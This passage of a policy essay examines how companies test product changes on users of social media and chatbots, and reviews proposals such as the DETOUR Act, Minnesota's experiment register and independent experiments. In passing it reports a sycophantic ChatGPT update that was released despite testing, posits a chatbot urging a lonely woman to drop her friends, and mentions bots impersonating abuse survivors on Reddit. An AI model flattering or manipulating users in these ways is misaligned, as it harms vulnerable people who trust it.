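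A company's relationship with its users could also justify either looser or stricter rules. People tell ChatGPT things they wouldn't tell a stranger with a questionnaire, and some would find it hard to stop using it. Doctors owe their patients more than a stranger would because patients trust and depend on them, and a company whose users tell its chatbot about their marriages is in a somewhat similar position.

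The risk to the user is the same whoever runs the test. A chatbot that encourages a lonely woman to drop her friends is as bad for her if a start-up wrote the instruction as if a psychologist did, but only the psychologist would have needed permission.

The current arrangement also encourages companies to keep their results secret, because doing so lets them avoid the criticism that Facebook got in 2014 and makes their research look more like routine product improvement.

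A sensible way to make the rules more equal would be to treat tests with similar risks alike, whoever runs them. Changing the colour of a button doesn't need a committee's approval at a company or a university, but an experiment likely to affect the mood of vulnerable people should get an independent review at both.

### Review boards inside companies

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, proposed company review boards in a short 2013 essay, *Consumer Subject Review Boards*, a year before the row over Facebook. A government agency or the industry would first commission a statement of ethical principles for research on consumers. Each company that studied its customers on a large scale would then set up a small committee of employees with different training, such as law and engineering. The committee could quickly approve projects clearly meant to benefit customers and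 look harder at the rest, such as Calo's example of a study of how long cinemagoers will sit through adverts before demanding a refund.

Facebook's internal review panel came close to this, though nobody outside the company set its principles. Such a board is cheap to run, since it mostly takes some employees' time, and it can work quickly because its members already understand the product.

But employees may be reluctant to block something their bosses want, and the bosses may overrule them, as OpenAI's reportedly did with the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. Calo's board would have a formal power to say no, whereas that team could only give its opinion, but a company can take that power away. Outsiders would need some way of finding out when it had.

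### The DETOUR Act

The US Senate's *DETOUR Act* would require online services with more than 100 million logged-in users in a 30-day period to have review boards and obtain consent. Two Democrats, Mark Warner and Amy Klobuchar, and two Republicans, Deb Fischer and John Thune, sponsored the 2023 version.

Much of the bill concerns designs that trick people into giving up their data, but its research provisions cover behavioural or psychological experiments meant to "alter or manipulate the emotions of users". A company couldn't divide users into groups for such an experiment unless each user had specifically agreed, and accepting the terms of service wouldn't count. The company's review board could approve, change or reject these experiments. The company would have to tell the FTC who sat on the board, what it paid them and what conflicts of interest they had. The FTC would write rules to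 keep the boards independent.

The bill is stricter than the Common Rule in some ways:

| | Common Rule | DETOUR Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Mainly institutions doing federally funded research | Services with over 100 million logged-in users |
| What it covers | Research meant to contribute to general knowledge | Experiments designed to alter users' emotions |
| Can the board waive consent? | Yes, for some low-risk studies | No |
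| Children | Usually need a parent's permission | Nobody under 17 can give valid consent |
| What participants learn afterwards | More about the study, whenever appropriate | Its general purpose, in notices at least every 90 days |

Augusta Free Press' *DETOUR Act seeks to provide more transparency for social media users* quotes a supporter who complained that "secret psychological experiments conducted by corporations are everywhere online". The bill would probably have stopped Facebook from running its emotional contagion study without asking users first.

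It would do less about the chatbot tests that have caused trouble since, because so much depends on what the experimenter intended. OpenAI could say that it tested the April 2025 update to find out whether people preferred its answers, not to alter their emotions. But a company that openly tried to make lonely users happier would need consent from each of them, and couldn't try this on unhappy 15-year-olds at all, even if their parents agreed.

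The consent rule also applies only when a company divides its users into groups. A company could avoid it by giving the new version to everybody at once.

The 2023 bill was Warner's third attempt, according to The Deep Dive's *Bipartisan Group of US Senators Reintroduce Bill to Protect Consumers*. It lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Thune became Senate majority leader the same month, but Congress doesn't appear to have passed any later version.

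### Would companies just stop testing?

The main risk of making companies follow university rules is that a company in a hurry will launch a change untested if a test needs a committee's approval and a launch doesn't. Most of the ideas that companies test don't work, and without tests they would release many of them to everyone.

Suppose an update to ChatGPT seriously harms one user in a thousand. OpenAI said in 2025 that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. Testing the update on 1% of them would harm 5,000 people, while releasing it untested to all of them would harm 500,000.

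However, the test protects the other 495,000 only if the company notices the harm to the 5,000, and OpenAI released its sycophantic update despite testing it. A test that measures whether people come back will protect the company's revenue better than its users' health, so discouraging such tests loses less than it first appears. Something is still lost, because even a crude test can reveal that a new version is obviously broken.

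Lawmakers could avoid much of the problem by regulating product changes instead of experiments. A company that wanted its chatbot to be more affectionate towards teenagers would then need a review whether it tried this on 1% of them or all of them. The reviewers could require a small trial first, and the company would gain nothing by skipping it. But somebody would have to define which changes are serious enough to need review, and companies would fight such a rule much harder than one about experiments, because it would give outsiders a say over the product itself.

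### Minnesota's register of experiments

Minnesota took a milder approach that lets companies experiment freely but requires disclosure. The Minnesota Legislature's *Transparency Requirements for Social Media Platforms* (2025) orders social media companies to post on their websites a description of every product experiment on 1,000 or more users, including what each group received.

According to After Babel, state representative Zack Stephenson championed the bill, and Ravi Iyer, a former research manager at Meta, had advised the state attorney general's office on how technology affects young people. The law took effect on 1 July 2025. The Star Tribune's *‘Speech-police regime’* lists product experiments among the things companies such as Meta, Snapchat and X would have to disclose.

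The threshold of 1,000 users seems well chosen. By Lehr's rule, an experiment on 1,000 people in two equal groups can reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.18 or more. Companies usually look for much smaller effects, so they couldn't learn much from tests small enough to fall outside the law.

The rule on results is weaker. A company must report how each experiment changed users' viewing of, or engagement with, three kinds of content: content that users consider high or low quality, content that does or doesn't match their stated preferences, and content that breaks the platform's policies. It doesn't have to report whether users spent more time on the service or became lonelier. If Meta tested a warmer AI character on Instagram, it would arguably have to describe the test, but not say whether users grew dependent on the character.

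Even a bare list of tests would help researchers in Europe. They could look up the test of the warmer character before applying for its results, instead of having to guess that it exists.

NetChoice (2025), a trade association for technology companies, sued Minnesota the day before the law took effect, arguing that it forces companies to speak, exposes their trade secrets and demands data from all over the world. Project DISCO, an industry blog, had already argued that the Minnesota proposals would compel speech in violation of the First Amendment.

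Protecting trade secrets is a reasonable argument against disclosing the details of a ranking formula or a chatbot's instructions. It is a much less convincing argument against disclosing that a company showed half of some group a friendlier chatbot, which a competitor could partly discover by using the product. A law could also let companies wait six months before publishing, which would protect a product launch but be too late to warn the people in the test.

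The free-speech argument may be harder to answer, because companies have defeated some other transparency rules in American courts. Minnesota's legislators evidently still think the clause is worth having, since they kept it when they amended the section in 2026, in the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 111*. The amended version takes effect in July 2027. Users probably can't enforce the clause themselves. An early version of the bill left enforcement to the attorney general and gave individuals no right to sue, according to the Minnesota House Research Department's summary, *H.F. 4400*.

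A register could also become too long to read. If three companies post 20,000 experiments a year, the few that matter will be hard to find, and the companies might not object. Researchers can search the US register of clinical trials, which has hundreds of thousands of entries, because every entry follows a standard form, but Minnesota's law does not set one.

### What companies tell European regulators

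Companies could describe their experiments in the reports on risks and safeguards that the EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest services to publish each year. In *Measuring Risk*, Chapman and Steinberg (2026) compared Meta's and TikTok's 2025 reports with internal documents made public in American lawsuits.

TikTok's report listed its screen-time tools among its safeguards but gave few details about whether they worked, although the court documents show that the company had studied this carefully. Before approving the tools, TikTok's leaders decided they would accept at most a 5% drop in the time that groups such as minors and excessive users spent on the app. An expert for the plaintiffs reported that, in an A/B test, minors' time on the app fell by about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 minutes at weekends. The heaviest users among 13- to 17-year-olds, the top 10%, were spending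 more than four hours a day on TikTok.

TikTok also had an internal study of its "take a break" videos, which found that 91% of users watched less than five seconds of them. In its European report, the company instead gave figures such as the number of EU users who had filtered out particular words or hashtags (2.6 million), which don't measure whether anyone was better off.

The comparison is a little unfair to TikTok. Some of the documents are several years old, many concern only American users, and most of those released so far support the people suing the company. But TikTok clearly had better evidence about its safeguards than it put in its report. Chapman and Steinberg want future reports to include measurements of whether each safeguard works.

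Companies might respond by measuring less, but under the DSA that is also risky. In February 2026, the European Commission said that TikTok hadn't adequately assessed how features like infinite scroll could harm people's well-being (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). In November it reached a similar view about feeds that keep showing people videos about sadness, isolation or body image (Isola, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, 2026). Both findings are preliminary, and TikTok can contest them. If they lead to large fines, companies will have a good reason to run experiments on harm and show regulators the results.

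It's too early to say whether the 2026 reports describe experiments any better. Companies had not published all of them by 1 December, when *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reviewed their main themes. Child safety was the most prominent, and companies now included generative AI in their assessments of every kind of harm. Google had added the risk of unhealthy relationships with chatbots. This is some progress, but a company can list a risk without having tested it.

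### Experiments that last a year

A one-week test can't show what a year of using a product does to people. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) therefore proposes that platforms continuously run "holdout" experiments, in which they exempt some users from design changes for at least 12 months. The platforms would publish the overall results and let an independent auditor check them. They would also have to measure and disclose the harm their recommendation systems do to groups at particular risk.

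Companies can do this if they want to. Facebook has kept a random 0.5% of its users free of adverts since 2013. In 2024 the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, including some at Meta, used that group to study how much adverts bother people. Users with and without adverts valued Facebook about equally.

A year-long holdout would be harder with a chatbot. At the pace Meta updated its AI characters, people in the holdout would end up about ten versions behind, and the company would have to pay to keep the old model running. They would also miss safety improvements, such as better answers to someone who is suicidal. The company could give them the safety fixes, but then it would no longer be comparing the old chatbot with the new one. It would probably be better to hold back a single feature, such as the chatbot's memory of past conversations or a friendlier default tone, and update everything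 else.

### Letting outsiders start an experiment

Under all these remedies, the company still chooses most of the questions. Thorburn, Stray and Bengani (2024), in *Experiments are the Best Kind of Transparency*, argue that "at least some power to initiate experiments should lie outside platforms". One of their worries is that companies forced to publish their results will avoid embarrassing questions. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) adds that fear of lawsuits and the need to protect revenue already limit what platforms are willing to test.

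Thorburn and colleagues sketch a law under which researchers would propose an experiment and a scientific body, such as the US National Science Foundation, would decide whether it should go ahead. The researchers would then design it and the platform's engineers would run it, perhaps as an extra group in the company's existing testing system. Research funders, the platform or both would pay. The proposal would still go through a university's ethics review, which usually requires participants to consent.

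The nearest precedent is Meta's work with academics on the 2020 election, but the proposed law would take away the company's veto.

A regulator could also order a test itself, and existing laws might allow it. The DSA requires the largest services to have an independent audit every year, and the EU's rules for auditors mention "tests", a term that includes experiments. Thorburn and colleagues think the term could cover most of the experiments that interest researchers, if auditors read it to include randomised trials. Auditors are willing to disagree with companies. Scott and Jahangir report that Pornhub's auditor rejected its reasons for not checking ages across the whole site and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. But the company pays for its audit, and an auditor may be reluctant to add the cost of a large experiment.

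Britain has gone further, at least in law. Its Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets the competition regulator require the most powerful technology firms to change their usual conduct and carry out a specified test. The power is for questions about competition, so the regulator couldn't use it just to find out whether a chatbot makes people lonely. Parliament could give a similar power to the online safety regulator.

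In the United States, forcing a platform to reorder posts for an academic study could violate the First Amendment, as Thorburn and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that a company facing a lawsuit might choose to run an experiment in its own defence. States could also negotiate for such an experiment when they settle a case, since a company can agree to things that a legislature couldn't impose.

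Users could also object that an outsider's experiment might expose them to something the company would never have released. Asking for their consent would meet most of that objection and still leave plenty of participants. If only one in a thousand of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users agreed, an experiment would have half a million participants and could reliably detect an effect as small as about d = 0.008. These volunteers might differ from other users, as volunteers often do, but they would be using their own accounts on the real service.

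### Standing panels of volunteers

Researchers could also recruit a permanent panel of users who agree in advance to take part in a series of experiments. Researchers would not have to find new participants each time and could follow the same people for years. Northeastern University already has a similar panel, the National Internet Observatory, built with about $16 million from the National Science Foundation. Researchers use it mainly to record what volunteers do and see online, rather than to run experiments.

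The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, run by Stray and others, invited outside teams to submit new ways of ordering a social media feed and tested the winning entries on volunteers through a browser extension. The project's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* reports that it recorded 196 million items participants saw over six months, and that the organisers plan to anonymise the data and release it to other researchers.

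A similar panel for chatbots would need the company's help to compare unreleased versions. OpenAI's "alpha" testers, who choose to try models early, could be the start of one if the company also randomly assigned them to versions and measured their well-being.

General consent of this kind isn't fully informed, because people can't know what they will face a year later. The panel's organisers could explain each experiment soon afterwards, let people leave at any time and ask for consent again before any risky experiment. A panel would also share the main weakness of other volunteer studies, perhaps more severely, because few people would sign up for years of experiments.

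### Asking the community first

The Reddit experiment upset people partly because nobody had asked the forum first. J. Nathan Matias, who founded the Citizens and Technology Lab where Sarah Gilbert works, had shown years earlier that researchers could ask. He worked with the moderators of r/science, a very large forum, to test whether displaying its rules at the top of a discussion made newcomers behave better. Software randomly chose whether to display the rules in each of 2,190 discussions. Newcomers who saw the rules were more than 8 percentage points more likely to follow them, and discussions that displayed them drew about 70% more newcomers on average.

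This approach takes researchers more time and somewhat limits their freedom. Moderators will prefer studies that help them run the forum, and they may refuse one that could embarrass them. They are also volunteers whom the members usually haven't elected, so it is doubtful that they can consent for everyone else.

An ethics committee can protect each participant, while the moderators speak for the forum, whose interests the committee may overlook. The moderators' agreement seems enough for an experiment that posts a notice about the forum's rules, but it wouldn't have been enough for one that used bots pretending to be survivors of sexual abuse.

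Most chatbots have no community to ask, because each user talks to the chatbot alone. A company could consult a panel of its users or a mental health charity, but neither would have the authority that moderators have on their own forum.

### The gap in the proposals for chatbots

Most of these ideas come from the debate over social media, and lawmakers have been slow to adapt them to AI. Recent AI laws do require companies to publish some safety information, but mainly about catastrophic risks. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. That definition excludes small harms spread across many users, such as a chatbot making a million people slightly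 lonelier.

Minnesota's clause on experiments would be the easiest of these measures to extend. It covers social media, so a separate chatbot such as ChatGPT probably falls outside it. A version for chatbots could require a company of any size to describe any test on 1,000 or more users and to publish any measurements of their well-being. This would cover Chai's tests, which had at least 10,000 people in each group. Chai's companion app is far too small for the DETOUR Act, which has a threshold of 100 million users, or for the strictest parts of the DSA.
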